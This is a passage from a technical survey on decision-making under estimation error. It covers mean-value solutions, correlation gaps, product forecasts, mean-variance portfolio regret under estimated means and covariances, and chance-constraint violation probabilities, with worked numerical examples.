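A planner who can respond to prices after seeing them usually gains when they vary. A planner whose forecast leaves out the variance therefore undervalues flexibility, like the buyer who would not pay a fee of 1 to choose a supplier after seeing the price. In *The Value of Stochastic Modeling in Two-Stage Stochastic Programs with Cost Uncertainty*, Delage, Arroyo and Ye (2014) nevertheless find that ignoring the variance is safe in one sense. They study the mean-value solution, the first-stage decision that would be best if every uncertain quantity equalled its mean.

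Let h(x, ξ) be the profit from decision x after the planner has responded to ξ as well as possible. If ξ appears only in the objective, each possible response has a profit that is linear in ξ. The planner picks the most profitable response, so h is the maximum of several linear functions and is therefore convex in ξ. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the mean:

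E[h(x, ξ)] ≥ h(x, μ).

The right-hand side is a lower bound on expected profit for every distribution with mean μ, and the mean-value solution maximises this bound. No other decision can guarantee a higher expected profit, because the uncertain quantities might always equal their means. The mean-value solution therefore maximises the worst expected profit over all distributions with the given mean and a covariance matrix below a stated limit. This holds even if some decisions must be whole numbers.

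In the supplier example, the mean-value buyer pays 10 on average, however much supplier B's price varies. A buyer who pays the fee pays 9 on average, but would pay 11 if B's price did not vary. So the mean-value solution has the best guarantee, but it still has a regret of 1. Knowing the variance exactly may not improve the guarantee, since all the variance could come from an extreme price that almost never occurs.

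The result also assumes that the mean is right. In earlier slides, *The Value of Stochastic Modeling in Two-Stage Stochastic Programs*, Delage, Arroyo and Ye (2013) allow for an error in the mean by maximising the lowest value of h(x, μ) over a region of plausible means. The region shrinks as data accumulate, and the planner needs no distribution around each mean.

The guarantee leaves open how much a planner could gain from a full model of the distribution. Delage and colleagues measure the most a planner could gain by the worst-case regret of the mean-value solution. Calculating this regret exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so they calculate an upper bound. They hold the mean-value solution's second-stage response fixed and compare the solution with a decision made after seeing the outcome. The resulting loss is convex in the uncertain quantities ξ.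 If ξ lies in a diamond-shaped region, a distribution on the region's corners therefore gives the largest average loss, and they only need to calculate the loss at two corners for each uncertain quantity.

This limit covers the perfect-information gap as well as the regret, so it can be much too high. In the supplier example, a buyer who knew B's price in advance would pay 8 on average without any fee, so the limit would be at least 2, twice the true regret.

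They applied the method to airlines, which sign contracts for aircraft 10 to 20 years ahead and often plan for a single scenario. The airline first chooses how many aircraft of each type to own. Once it knows the profit on each flight, it assigns aircraft to flights, rents any that it lacks and leases out any that it doesn't need. The slides give the details of three cases:

| Aircraft types | Flights | Standard deviation of flight profits, relative to the mean | Limit on the gain from a full model |
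|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 4% to 53% | 6% |
| 4 | 240 | 2% to 20% | 1% |
| 13 | 535 | 2% to 58% | 7% |

In the second case, a full model of the distribution could raise expected profit by at most 1%, so it is hardly worth building. A limit of 7% is less decisive, because 7% of an airline's profit could pay for a lot of modelling. The true gain might be far smaller, but we can't tell from this calculation.

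The argument fails if the uncertain quantities enter the constraints. In the stock-ordering problem, demand limits how much the seller can sell, which is why planning for mean demand alone was so costly there.

### Treating dependent quantities as independent

Forecasters often know how likely each event is but not how the events are related, so they commonly assume independence. In *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009) ask how much loss this assumption can cause when each of n customers needs a service with a known probability. For a given decision, they define the correlation gap as the expected cost under the worst joint distribution with those probabilities, divided by the expected cost under independence.

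The gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, if the cost never falls when customers are added and is submodular, meaning that an extra customer adds less to the cost when there are already more customers to serve. For example, suppose that ten shops each need a delivery on 10% of days, and that one van can serve them all for 100 a day. If their needs are independent, at least one shop needs the van on 65% of days, so the average cost is 65 a day. In the worst case, no two shops ever need it on the same day, so the van runs every day and costs 100, or 1.54 times as much. With n shops that each need the van with probability 1/n, the ratio approaches e/(e − 1) as n grows, so the bound can't be lowered.

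The bound carries over to decisions. Let g(x) be the worst expected cost of decision x, I(x) its expected cost under independence, and κ the largest correlation gap. If x_I minimises I and x_R minimises g, then

g(x_I) ≤ κI(x_I) ≤ κI(x_R) ≤ κg(x_R).

A planner who assumes independence therefore has a worst-case cost at most 58% above that of the most cautious planner. In *Price of Correlations in Stochastic Optimization*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2012) call the loss from ignoring correlations the price of correlations.

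But the bound compares two worst cases, so it does not limit regret under the true distribution. Suppose the shops could pay 50 a day for unlimited deliveries instead of hiring the van when they need it. A planner who assumes independence expects hiring to cost 65 a day on average, and so accepts the offer. If all ten shops actually need deliveries on the same days, the van would run on 10% of days and cost 10 a day on average. The regret is 40 a day, and the planner pays five times the lowest attainable cost. With more shops, each needing the van less often, this ratio can be as large as we like.

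For other costs, Agrawal and colleagues obtain bounds by dividing the total cost among the customers. The shares must recover the cost up to a factor β, and no customer's share may rise when others join. If customers join one at a time and the shares they would pay on joining add up to at most η times the total cost, the correlation gap is at most ηβe/(e − 1). For a submodular cost, charging each customer the extra cost of joining makes β and η both equal to 1. When the problem is to choose where to build facilities without capacity limits, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of customers.

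The loss can be very large when the cost is supermodular, meaning that an extra customer adds more to the cost when there are already more customers to serve. In another of their examples, n customers each need one unit of capacity with probability ½. Capacity bought in advance costs 1 per unit for up to n − 1 units, but n + 2 in total for all n. Each missing unit costs 2ⁿ later. With ten customers, a missing unit costs 1,024, but if the customers' needs are independent, the chance that all ten need capacity is only 1 in 1,024. The planner therefore buys nine units, for an expected total cost of 9 + 1 = 10, rather than all ten for 12.

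If either all ten customers need capacity or none does, with equal odds, the forecast still has every mean and variance right, and only its correlations are wrong. The planner is one unit short half the time and pays 521 on average, whereas buying all ten units would have cost 12. With 20 customers, the two costs are about 524,000 and 22. If capacity is a fixed limit that no one can extend later, ignoring correlation affects the probability of violating that limit instead.

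Losses can be large even when the cost is not supermodular. Suppose 10,000 items are split into 100 groups of 100, each item needs service with probability 1%, and the cost is the largest number of items that need service in any one group. With this cost, serving two sets of items together never costs more than serving them separately. If the items need service independently, the expected cost is about 4. If the items in a group always need service together, and exactly one group needs it at a time, the cost is 100.

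### Forecasting two factors separately

Many costs are the product of two uncertain quantities, such as the number of customers and the travel time to each. For quantities T and D,

E[TD] = E[T]E[D] + Cov(T, D),

so multiplying two separate forecasts leaves out the covariance. Suppose a depot at site A is 20 minutes from its customers on dry days and 40 on wet days, which are equally common. Customers place 50 orders on dry days and 150 on wet days. The separate means are 30 minutes and 100 orders, which suggests 3,000 minutes of travel a day. The true average is 3,500. Site B is always 32 minutes away and needs 3,200 minutes a day. Separate forecasts lead the firm to choose A, with a regret of 300 minutes, or about 9%. If B were 36 minutes away, A would be the right choice and the same covariance error would do no harm.

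*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2022) proves that the loss from forecasting factors separately has no general limit, even with unlimited data and perfectly estimated means. The proof uses pairs of options, where each option's cost is the product of two factors. In the first option, one factor is 0 and the other is N, with either equally likely to be the 0, so the cost is always 0. In the second, both factors are slightly below N/2. With N = 20, multiplying the separate means gives the first option an estimated cost of 100, while a second option with both factors at 9.9 has a cost of 98. The planner therefore chooses the second option and incurs a cost of 98 instead of 0. Adding more such pairs makes the total loss arbitrarily large, while the best attainable cost stays the same.

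They also give two conditions under which separate forecasts are optimal. Either the uncertain quantities enter the cost linearly, or the two factors in each product are independent given the observed features. In the depot example, the firm could forecast orders and travel times separately for wet and dry days, multiply the two forecasts for each kind of day and average the results. It could also forecast the product directly. Neither method requires a full joint distribution.

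Cameron and colleagues tested the effect in a simulation where a firm could open one of 20 possible sites for 20 customers. A hidden factor such as the weather linked demand to travel times for half of the sites. Forecasting demand and travel times separately worked as well as forecasting their product when the two were uncorrelated. It did increasingly badly as positive correlation grew, because it underestimated the cost of the affected sites. With negative correlation, separate forecasts overestimated that cost, but the firm still tended to choose the right site.

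Published plans for bus routes, shared taxis, supply chains and deliveries also multiply forecasts of demand by forecasts of travel times or costs. These quantities can be correlated. Rain, for instance, slows traffic and increases the demand for taxis in rush hour. Cameron and colleagues could not obtain the raw data behind any of these plans, so nobody has yet measured how much regret results from forecasting the quantities separately.

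## How errors in means and covariances multiply in portfolio choice

When certainty equivalence holds, a wrong covariance matrix does no harm because it never multiplies the decision. In portfolio choice it does. An investor puts a fraction of wealth wᵢ into each of N risky assets and the rest into a riskless asset such as Treasury bills. Let μ hold the assets' mean returns above the riskless rate, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of returns. The mean-variance investor, whom Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, maximises

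U(w) = wᵀμ − (γ/2)wᵀΣw,

where γ is the investor's risk aversion. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best holding, w* = Σ⁻¹μ/γ, and the plug-in holding is ŵ = Σ̂⁻¹μ̂/γ.

Utility here is a return: an investor with a utility of 0.5% a month is as well off as one who earns a certain 0.5% above the riskless rate. The highest attainable utility is θ²/(2γ). The Sharpe ratio of a portfolio is its mean excess return divided by its standard deviation, and θ is the highest Sharpe ratio that any portfolio of these assets can reach. The quadratic law is exact in this problem:

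regret = (γ/2)(ŵ − w*)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w*).

Suppose there is one risky asset, with a monthly mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 5%, and γ is 3. The best holding is 133% of wealth, so the investor borrows a third, and utility is 0.67% a month. Regret as a share of that utility is the square of the relative error in the holding. Overestimating the mean by half makes the holding 1.5 times too large, so regret is 25%. Underestimating the variance by a third has the same effect. An investor who makes both mistakes holds 2.25 times the best amount, and regret is 156%, about three times the sum of the separate regrets. Because this is more than 100%, the investor would do better to own no risky assets at all. If the investor instead overestimates both the mean and the variance by half, the errors cancel.

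### Small eigenvalues

With several assets, the inverse covariance matrix can turn a small error in the means into huge positions. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an extreme example. Two assets each have a mean return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so the investor should hold equal amounts. If the estimated mean of the first asset is 9%, the optimiser puts 635% of the risky portfolio into it and −535% into the second. The negative weight means a short sale, in which the investor borrows the asset and sells it.

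The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix explain this. Each one is the variance of a particular combination of the assets, and these combinations are uncorrelated with one another. Here, the combination that holds both assets equally has an eigenvalue of 0.0796. The combination that buys one and sells the other has an eigenvalue of only 0.0004, because the two returns nearly cancel. If the covariance matrix is right and the means are wrong by e, then

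regret = (1/2γ) Σₖ eₖ²/λₖ,

where eₖ is the part of the error along the k-th combination and λₖ is its eigenvalue. An error in the difference between the two means therefore costs 199 times as much as an equally large error that they share. To the optimiser, a small difference in means looks like a nearly riskless profit. With γ = 3, the one-point error costs 2.1% a year, or 78% of attainable utility.

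Estimating the covariance matrix from returns makes the problem worse, because the small eigenvalues tend to come out too small and the large ones too large. For ten uncorrelated assets with equal variances and 60 months of data, the estimated eigenvalues typically range from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the true value. In the directions with small estimated eigenvalues, the investor then divides errors in the mean by variances that are too low.

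Broadie, in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, describes portfolio optimisation with estimated parameters as "error maximization", because the optimiser gives more weight to assets whose means are overestimated and whose risks are underestimated. In his simulation of five assets with 24 months of data, one asset had a true mean of 1.4% a month but an estimated mean of 4.2%. The portfolio with the highest estimated return held only that asset, and it had the lowest true return of any portfolio on the estimated frontier (the portfolios that appear to offer the best return for their risk). The estimated minimum-variance portfolio, which doesn't use the means, was close to the true one.

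### Chopra and Ziemba's ranking

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of error is Chopra and Ziemba's *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances*, first published in 1993. *A note on effect of errors in input parameters on mean-variance efficient portfolios* (Dupačová and Petráš, 2015) describes and extends the experiment. Chopra and Ziemba took monthly returns from 1980 to 1989 on ten randomly chosen stocks from the Dow Jones index and treated the historical moments as the true values. They then multiplied each mean by 1 + kε, where ε is a standard Gaussian random number and k was 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. They did the same separately for the variances and for the covariances, 100 times each.

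They measured the cash-equivalent loss, which is the percentage of the best portfolio's certainty-equivalent value that the investor loses by using the wrong inputs. With k = 0.10, the average loss was 2.4% for errors in means, 0.26% for errors in variances and 0.10% for errors in covariances. They concluded that a given percentage error in the means causes more than ten times as much loss as the same error in the variances, and more than twenty times as much as the same error in the covariances.

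This experiment did not allow short sales, and it had no riskless asset, so the investor was always fully invested. It also used a single level of risk aversion. Dupačová and Petráš repeated it with others, writing the risk penalty as λ times the variance. Their figures fit returns measured in percent, in which case γ = 200λ:

| λ | Equivalent γ | Loss from means | Loss from variances | Loss from covariances |
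|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 2.4% | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.34% | 1.9% | 0.85% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.49% |

The ranking reverses at a λ of about 0.1, because a very cautious investor with no riskless asset holds nearly the minimum-variance portfolio, which doesn't depend on the means. But a λ of 0.1 corresponds to a γ of about 20, far more caution than most portfolio studies assume, so this does little to weaken the original finding for ordinary investors.

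A more serious limitation is that Chopra and Ziemba gave all the inputs errors of the same percentage size and changed one kind of input at a time, whereas real estimation errors differ in size and occur together. For an asset with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.1, the typical error after 60 months of data is about 130% of the mean and 18% of the variance.

### Kan and Zhou's formulas

Kan and Zhou, in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (2007), replace the artificial errors with those that arise from estimating means and covariances from T months of past returns. They assume that returns are Gaussian and independent from month to month. The investor has a riskless asset, can sell short, and uses the sample mean and the maximum-likelihood covariance matrix.

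If the investor knows Σ and estimates only μ, the average regret is

N/(2γT).

The eigenvalues cancel because the squared error of the sample mean along each of the N uncorrelated combinations averages λₖ/T, and dividing by λₖ leaves 1/T. A nearly riskless combination magnifies errors more, but its mean is also easier to estimate. Small eigenvalues are therefore most dangerous when errors in the means don't shrink with them, as may happen with an analyst's forecasts.

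If the investor knows μ and estimates only Σ, the average regret is

(1 − k₁)θ²/(2γ), where k₁ = [T/(T − N − 2)] × [2 − T(T − 2)/((T − N − 1)(T − N − 4))].

This is a fixed percentage of attainable utility for a given N and T. If the investor estimates both, the average regret is

Suppose a mean-variance investor with risk aversion γ chooses among N risky assets, using the sample mean and the maximum-likelihood covariance estimate from T independent, normally distributed returns. For T > N + 4, the expected utility loss relative to the true optimal portfolio is (1 − k₁)θ²/(2γ) + [N/(2γT)] × m, where m = T²(T − 2)/[(T − N − 1)(T − N − 2)(T − N − 4)]. Here θ is the Sharpe ratio of the true optimal portfolio, and k₁ is the fraction of the optimal utility θ²/(2γ) that the investor expects to keep when only the covariance is estimated. The first term is therefore the loss from estimating the covariance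 alone. The second is the loss from estimating the mean alone, N/(2γT), multiplied by m because the covariance is also estimated.

The formulas require T > N + 4. The factor m is always above 1 and measures how much the estimated covariance matrix magnifies the loss from errors in the mean. Risk aversion cancels when we divide the loss by attainable utility, because a more cautious investor holds less of the same mix.

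With ten assets, 60 months of data and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2, θ² = 0.04. Estimating only the mean loses (10/60)/0.04, or 417% of attainable utility. Estimating only the covariance matrix gives k₁ = 0.57 and a loss of 43%. When both are estimated, m = 1.93, so the loss from the mean nearly doubles to 804% and the total is 847%. Of that total, 387 percentage points come from the interaction between the two errors. With γ = 3, the investor's utility falls from an attainable 0.67% a month to about −5%.

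The following cases come from Kan and Zhou's calculations, with losses as percentages of attainable utility:

| Assets | Months | Sharpe ratio | Mean alone | Covariance alone | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 0.2 | 417 | 43 | 387 | 847 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.2 | 208 | 14 | 75 | 298 |
| 10 | 480 | 0.2 | 52 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 59 |
| 25 | 60 | 0.2 | 1,042 | 337 | 5,212 | 6,590 |
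| 25 | 60 | 0.4 | 260 | 337 | 1,303 | 1,900 |

The older ranking holds when there are few assets relative to the number of months of data. With ten assets and 480 months, errors in the mean cause almost all of the loss. With 25 assets, 60 months and a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, errors in the covariance matrix alone cause a larger loss than errors in the mean alone.

In the first case, learning the mean is still more valuable. Knowing it exactly would cut the loss from 847% to 43%, while knowing the covariance matrix exactly would cut it to 417%. But an analyst who assumes that the covariance matrix is known, as many earlier studies did, would underestimate the loss by about half.

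More frequent data improve estimates of the variance but not of the mean, because the average return over five years depends only on the first and last prices. Palczewski and Palczewski (2014), in *Theoretical and empirical estimates of mean-variance portfolio sensitivity*, measure the effect on portfolio weights in eight sets of stock and bond data with 5 to 17 assets. If the market's Sharpe ratio is 1, errors in the covariance matrix typically account for 28% of the variability of the weights with monthly data and 14% with weekly data. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, both shares are about half as large.

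### Holding less

The plug-in holding is too large on average, by a factor of T/(T − N − 2), or 1.25 with ten assets and 60 months. It is also noisy, and the penalty for noise grows with the square of the holding. Kan and Zhou therefore ask what fraction c of the plug-in holding is best. The expected return grows in proportion to c and the risk penalty in proportion to c², which gives

c* = [(T − N − 1)(T − N − 4)/(T(T − 2))] × [θ²/(θ² + N/T)].

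The first factor corrects for error in the estimated covariance matrix and the second for error in the estimated mean. In the main example they are 0.65 and 0.19, which multiply to about an eighth, so the investor should hold only that fraction of the plug-in portfolio. This reduction raises average utility from −747% to +16% of the attainable level.

The second factor requires the true Sharpe ratio, which the investor doesn't know. Using only the first factor always beats the plug-in rule, but in this example it still leaves utility at −256%. The investor can instead estimate the Sharpe ratio from the same data and correct it downward, because the sample value is usually much too high.

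Kan and Zhou also add the estimated minimum-variance portfolio to the mix. With known moments it would serve no purpose, but its weights don't depend on the estimated means, so its errors partly offset those of the plug-in portfolio. Holding it has the same effect as pulling every asset's estimated mean towards a common value. The weight left on an asset's own average return is

Tψ²/(N + Tψ²),

where ψ² measures how much the true means differ, relative to risk. With their estimate of ψ = 0.13 for ten portfolios of New York stocks, this weight is only 17% after ten years of data. Philippe Jorion had proposed a similar shrinkage of the means in 1986, derived from a statistical argument about estimating means rather than from the investor's utility.

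Kan and Zhou compared the rules using moments calibrated to those ten portfolios and γ = 3. Knowing the moments would give a utility of 0.419% a month, and owning no risky assets gives zero:

| Rule | 60 months | 120 months | 240 months | 480 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | −5.12 | −1.53 | −0.41 | 0.03 |
| Scaled down by the first factor only | −1.91 | −0.88 | −0.26 | 0.07 |
| Scaled down with an estimated Sharpe ratio | −0.19 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
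| Jorion's shrinkage | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| With the minimum-variance portfolio added | −0.34 | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

With ten years of data or less, all five rules do worse on average than holding only the riskless asset. Even with 40 years of data, the best rule achieves only half of the attainable utility.

### Shrinking the covariance matrix

Another remedy is to make the covariance matrix less extreme. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf's 2004 method averages the sample matrix with one in which all variances are equal and all correlations are zero. This raises the smallest eigenvalues and lowers the largest.

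In the example with two nearly identical assets, giving the simple matrix a weight of 10% lowers the correlation from 0.99 to 0.891 and makes the smaller eigenvalue eleven times as large. An investor who wrongly believes that the first asset's mean is 9% now puts 76% of wealth into it and −1% into the second, instead of 452% and −381%. Regret falls from 2.1% a year to 0.05%, even though the original correlation of 0.99 was correct. If the first asset's mean really were 9%, however, the same shrinkage would cost 1.7% a year, because the investor would pass up a real opportunity.

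A deliberately wrong matrix can lead to a better decision, so closeness to the true matrix is a poor measure of an estimate's quality. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (Fonseca, 2026) shows which errors matter to an investor who minimises variance, has no riskless asset and can short without limit. Only errors in each asset's covariance with the best portfolio affect the decision to first order, and if that error is the same for every asset, it has no effect at all. Doubling the whole covariance matrix therefore does this investor no harm, but it halves every risky position of the investor with a riskless asset, who loses 25% of attainable utility.

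### Why a wrong constraint can help

Many funds ban short sales. If the best portfolio contains short positions, the ban hurts an investor who knows the true means and covariances, because it rules that portfolio out. Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, explain why the ban often helps an investor who has to estimate them.

The explanation is that the ban changes the portfolio in the same way as a change to the covariance matrix. Let S be the estimated matrix and w the portfolio that minimises ½wᵀSw when the weights must add up to 1 and none can be negative. Let δᵢ be the shadow price of the ban for asset i, which is zero for every asset that the investor holds. The optimality condition is

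Sw = v1 + δ,

where v is a number and 1 is a vector of ones. Now lower every entry Sᵢⱼ by δᵢ + δⱼ. With this new matrix, the left-hand side becomes v1, which is the condition for the minimum-variance portfolio without any ban. Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, in *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*, restate the general version of this result, which also covers upper limits on the weights.

The ban therefore lowers the covariances of exactly the assets that the investor would otherwise sell short. These assets tend to have the highest estimated covariances, which are also the most likely to be overestimated.

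For example, suppose two assets have standard deviations of 20% and 30%, and their estimated correlation is 0.9. Without a ban, the estimated minimum-variance portfolio is 164% in the first asset and −64% in the second. With the ban it is entirely in the first, as it would be without a ban if the correlation were 0.80 and the second standard deviation 24.9%. The outcome depends on the true correlation:

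| True correlation | Lowest possible standard deviation | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| 0.6 | 19.9% | 26.2% | 20.0% |

The ban raises risk by 2.4 points if the estimate is right and lowers it by 6.2 points if the true correlation is 0.6. This also explains why Jagannathan and Ma found that, with a ban in place, the plain sample covariance matrix performed as well as shrinkage, factor models and estimates from daily data. The ban had already prevented much of the harm from estimation error that those methods are meant to prevent. *On Reference-Regulated Multiperiod Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) notes a similar link between covariance shrinkage and limits on the overall size of the weights.

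### The 1/N comparison

The simplest way to avoid estimation error is to estimate nothing and put an equal share of wealth into each asset. DeMiguel and colleagues compared this 1/N rule with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. The models included the plug-in rule, Jorion's shrinkage, Kan and Zhou's combination and several portfolios with short-sale bans. None was consistently better than 1/N in Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return or turnover. The minimum-variance portfolio with a short-sale ban had the best Sharpe ratios of the 14, but its advantage over 1/N was not statistically significant in any data set.

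The 1/N rule has a regret of its own, which more data cannot reduce. If its Sharpe ratio is θ₀ and the investor puts the right amount into it, the regret is (θ² − θ₀²)/(2γ). The plug-in rule's regret is at least N/(2γT), so it can't do better on average until

T > N/(θ² − θ₀²).

With 25 assets and monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 for the best portfolio and 0.12 for 1/N, this takes about 3,100 months. DeMiguel and colleagues, using moments calibrated to the US stock market, find that it takes more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months of data.

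These numbers apply to the plug-in rule and depend on the Sharpe ratio of 1/N. If that ratio were 0.05 instead of 0.12, the same formula would give 1,250 months. DeMiguel and colleagues propose 1/N as a benchmark rather than a recommendation, and they expect optimisation to do better when there are few assets, much data and a large gap between the two Sharpe ratios.

Later work challenges the idea that an investor must choose between the two. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points to a 2011 result by Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou, who showed that the best combination of 1/N and an optimised rule can beat both. The reason is that 1/N is wrong in a fixed direction, while an unbiased estimated portfolio is wrong in a random one. Suppose 1/N loses 30% of attainable utility and the estimated portfolio loses 60% on average. A mix with two thirds in 1/N loses

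(2/3)² × 30% + (1/3)² × 60% = 20%.

The cross term is zero because the random errors average to zero. In practice, the investor also has to estimate the best mix, which reduces the gain.

### Training forecasts on portfolio loss

Recent work applies the integrated method to portfolios, training return forecasts on the loss of the resulting portfolio instead of on squared error.

*Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (Lee, Bae and Jeon, 2024) shows that, without constraints, the training signal is the vector of forecast errors multiplied by Σ⁻¹. In the example with two nearly identical assets, training would therefore concentrate on the difference between the two means, where an error causes 199 times as much regret.

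Lee and colleagues tested the method on the stocks of the Dow Jones and S&P 100 indices from 2010 to 2024, with a ban on short sales. As they gave portfolio loss more weight in training, forecast errors grew and regret fell. The forecasts became too high for the assets that the portfolio held and too low for the rest. They call these biases "features, not flaws". Some of the bias is harmless, because lowering the forecast for an asset that is already excluded doesn't change the portfolio.

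The concentration of the portfolios is more worrying. When no asset could exceed a fifth of the portfolio, the models trained only on portfolio loss always produced portfolios of exactly five stocks, however risk-averse the investor was. Training on single daily returns, which are mostly noise, may simply have taught the forecaster to concentrate the portfolio. The gains were also uneven. For the Dow Jones stocks with a risk-aversion parameter of 1, the Sharpe ratio was 0.52 with squared error alone, 1.31 with a weight of 75% on portfolio loss and 0.76 with portfolio loss alone. For the S&P 100 stocks at the lowest risk aversion, two of the three mixtures did worse than squared error alone.

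Mixing the two losses has become common, as in *Decision-informed Neural Networks with Large Language Model Integration for Portfolio Optimization* (2025) and *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization* (2026). The second paper explains that portfolio loss alone can give noisy or vanishing gradients because utility is nearly flat around the best portfolio.

Nosaka, Ikeda and Takano (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization via KKT-Based Reformulation*, keep the short-sale ban in place during training. They do this by writing the portfolio's optimality conditions into the training problem as constraints. An earlier method trains as though short sales were allowed, which gives a simple formula but prepares the forecaster for a different decision. They tested the methods from 2016 to 2025 on nine funds, each covering one sector of the US stock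 market. Every method used the same shrunken covariance matrix:

| Method | Sharpe ratio | Final wealth per $1 | Monthly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on portfolio loss with the ban | 1.14 | 6.49 | 0.86 |
| Trained on portfolio loss without the ban | 0.43 | 1.90 | 1.14 |
| Trained on squared error | 0.63 | 2.81 | 1.22 |
| 1/N | 0.93 | 3.48 | 0.03 |

Training on the wrong version of the decision was worse than ignoring the decision. The new method beat 1/N, but the evidence for that is weaker. Over ten years, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.3, so a lead of 0.2 could easily be luck, even after allowing for the correlation between the two portfolios' returns. The method also trades far more than 1/N. Trading costs of 0.1% of the amount traded would reduce its returns by about one percentage point a year.

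Other researchers train the covariance matrix. *Estimating Covariance for Global Minimum Variance Portfolio* (2025) does this for the minimum-variance portfolio and reports consistently better decisions than those based on estimates chosen for statistical accuracy. That portfolio ignores the means, so the interaction that Kan and Zhou found can't arise. *Decision-Focused Covariance Hybrid for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) addresses the full mean-variance problem, using predicted returns with a blend of a structured covariance matrix and one learned from portfolio results. Such training could in principle raise the estimated variance of a combination of assets whose mean return is hard to predict, and so limit the damage when that prediction is wrong.

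## How moment errors change the probability of violating a constraint

Under a chance constraint, the covariance matrix determines the safety margin as well as affecting the quality of the decision, so an error in it also changes how often the decision violates a limit. In a portfolio problem without such a constraint, the same error leaves the investor with a worse portfolio, but one that is still permitted.

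Power line limits are a typical chance constraint. Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett (2012), in *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, explain that an overloaded line heats up and sags, and trips only if the overload lasts. A grid operator can therefore accept overloads as long as they are rare.

### The Gaussian formula

Many limits apply to a sum in which each decision multiplies an uncertain quantity:

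Prob( ξᵀx ≤ b ) ≥ 1 − α,

where b is the limit. If ξ is Gaussian, the total ξᵀx is Gaussian too, with mean m = μᵀx and standard deviation s = √(xᵀΣx). The probability of staying within the limit is Φ((b − m)/s), so the constraint holds exactly when

μᵀx + z√(xᵀΣx) ≤ b, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α).

The safety margin is z standard deviations of the total, where z is 1.64 for an allowed violation probability α of 5%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation* (2023) derives the same formula for a controller facing Gaussian disturbances and notes that it is exact. For a given covariance matrix and an α of at most 50%, the decisions that satisfy the constraint form a convex set, which makes the problem easy to solve.

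A chance constraint limits how often violations occur, but not how large they are. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026), which uses the Gaussian formula, mentions conditional value at risk as an alternative. This is the average outcome in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For a Gaussian total and a 5% share, the constraint has the same form, with a multiplier of 2.06 instead of 1.64.

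### The true violation probability

Suppose a cable can carry 100 MW and the predicted standard deviation of its load is 10 MW. If the operator's target is a 5% chance of overload, it can connect customers until the predicted mean load reaches 83.6 MW, leaving a margin of 16.4 MW.

Let m̂ and ŝ be the predicted mean and standard deviation of the total. If the plug-in decision uses the whole allowance, then b = m̂ + zŝ, and

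violation probability = 1 − Φ( [zŝ − (m − m̂)]/s ).

The expression in square brackets is the margin that is left after the error in the mean has used up part of it. If the true standard deviation is 12.5 MW, the forecast is 20% too low. The margin is then only 1.32 true standard deviations, and the cable is overloaded 9.4% of the time. If the standard deviation is right but the predicted mean is 0.3 standard deviations too low, the violation probability is 8.9%. The table shows the effect of these errors at stricter targets:

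| Target | Standard deviation 20% too low | Mean 0.3 standard deviations too low | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 15.5% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.67% | 0.26% | 1.5% |

At a target violation probability of 0.1%, the error in the standard deviation makes violations almost seven times as likely, and the error in the mean makes them 2.6 times as likely. The standard deviation error shrinks the margin by a fifth, so it has a larger effect when the margin has to be wide.

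For small errors, the violation probability rises by about

φ(z) × [ (m − m̂)/s + z(s − ŝ)/s ].

The rise in violation probability is proportional to the error, whereas regret in a smooth problem is proportional to the error squared. At a 5% target, predicting the mean 0.1 standard deviations too low raises the violation probability to 6.1%, and an error half that size raises it to 5.5%. As in the stock-ordering problem, a mean that is too low and a standard deviation that is too high can cancel each other out. A constraint that doesn't bind under the forecast has slack, which can absorb some error.

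Equal errors in opposite directions do not fully cancel. A standard deviation that is 20% too high lowers the violation probability from 5% to 2.4%, but if errors of +20% and −20% are equally likely, the average violation probability is 5.9%.

As in portfolio choice, optimisation makes harmful errors more likely. Suppose a planner can choose between two equally good options and picks the one with the lower predicted standard deviation, because it needs less margin. If each prediction is independently 20% too high or 20% too low, the prediction for the chosen option is too low three times out of four, and the average violation probability is 7.7%. With ten options, it is 9.4%. *Ambiguous Chance-Constrained Binary Programs under Mean-Covariance Information* (Zhang, Jiang and Shen, 2016) calls the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse.

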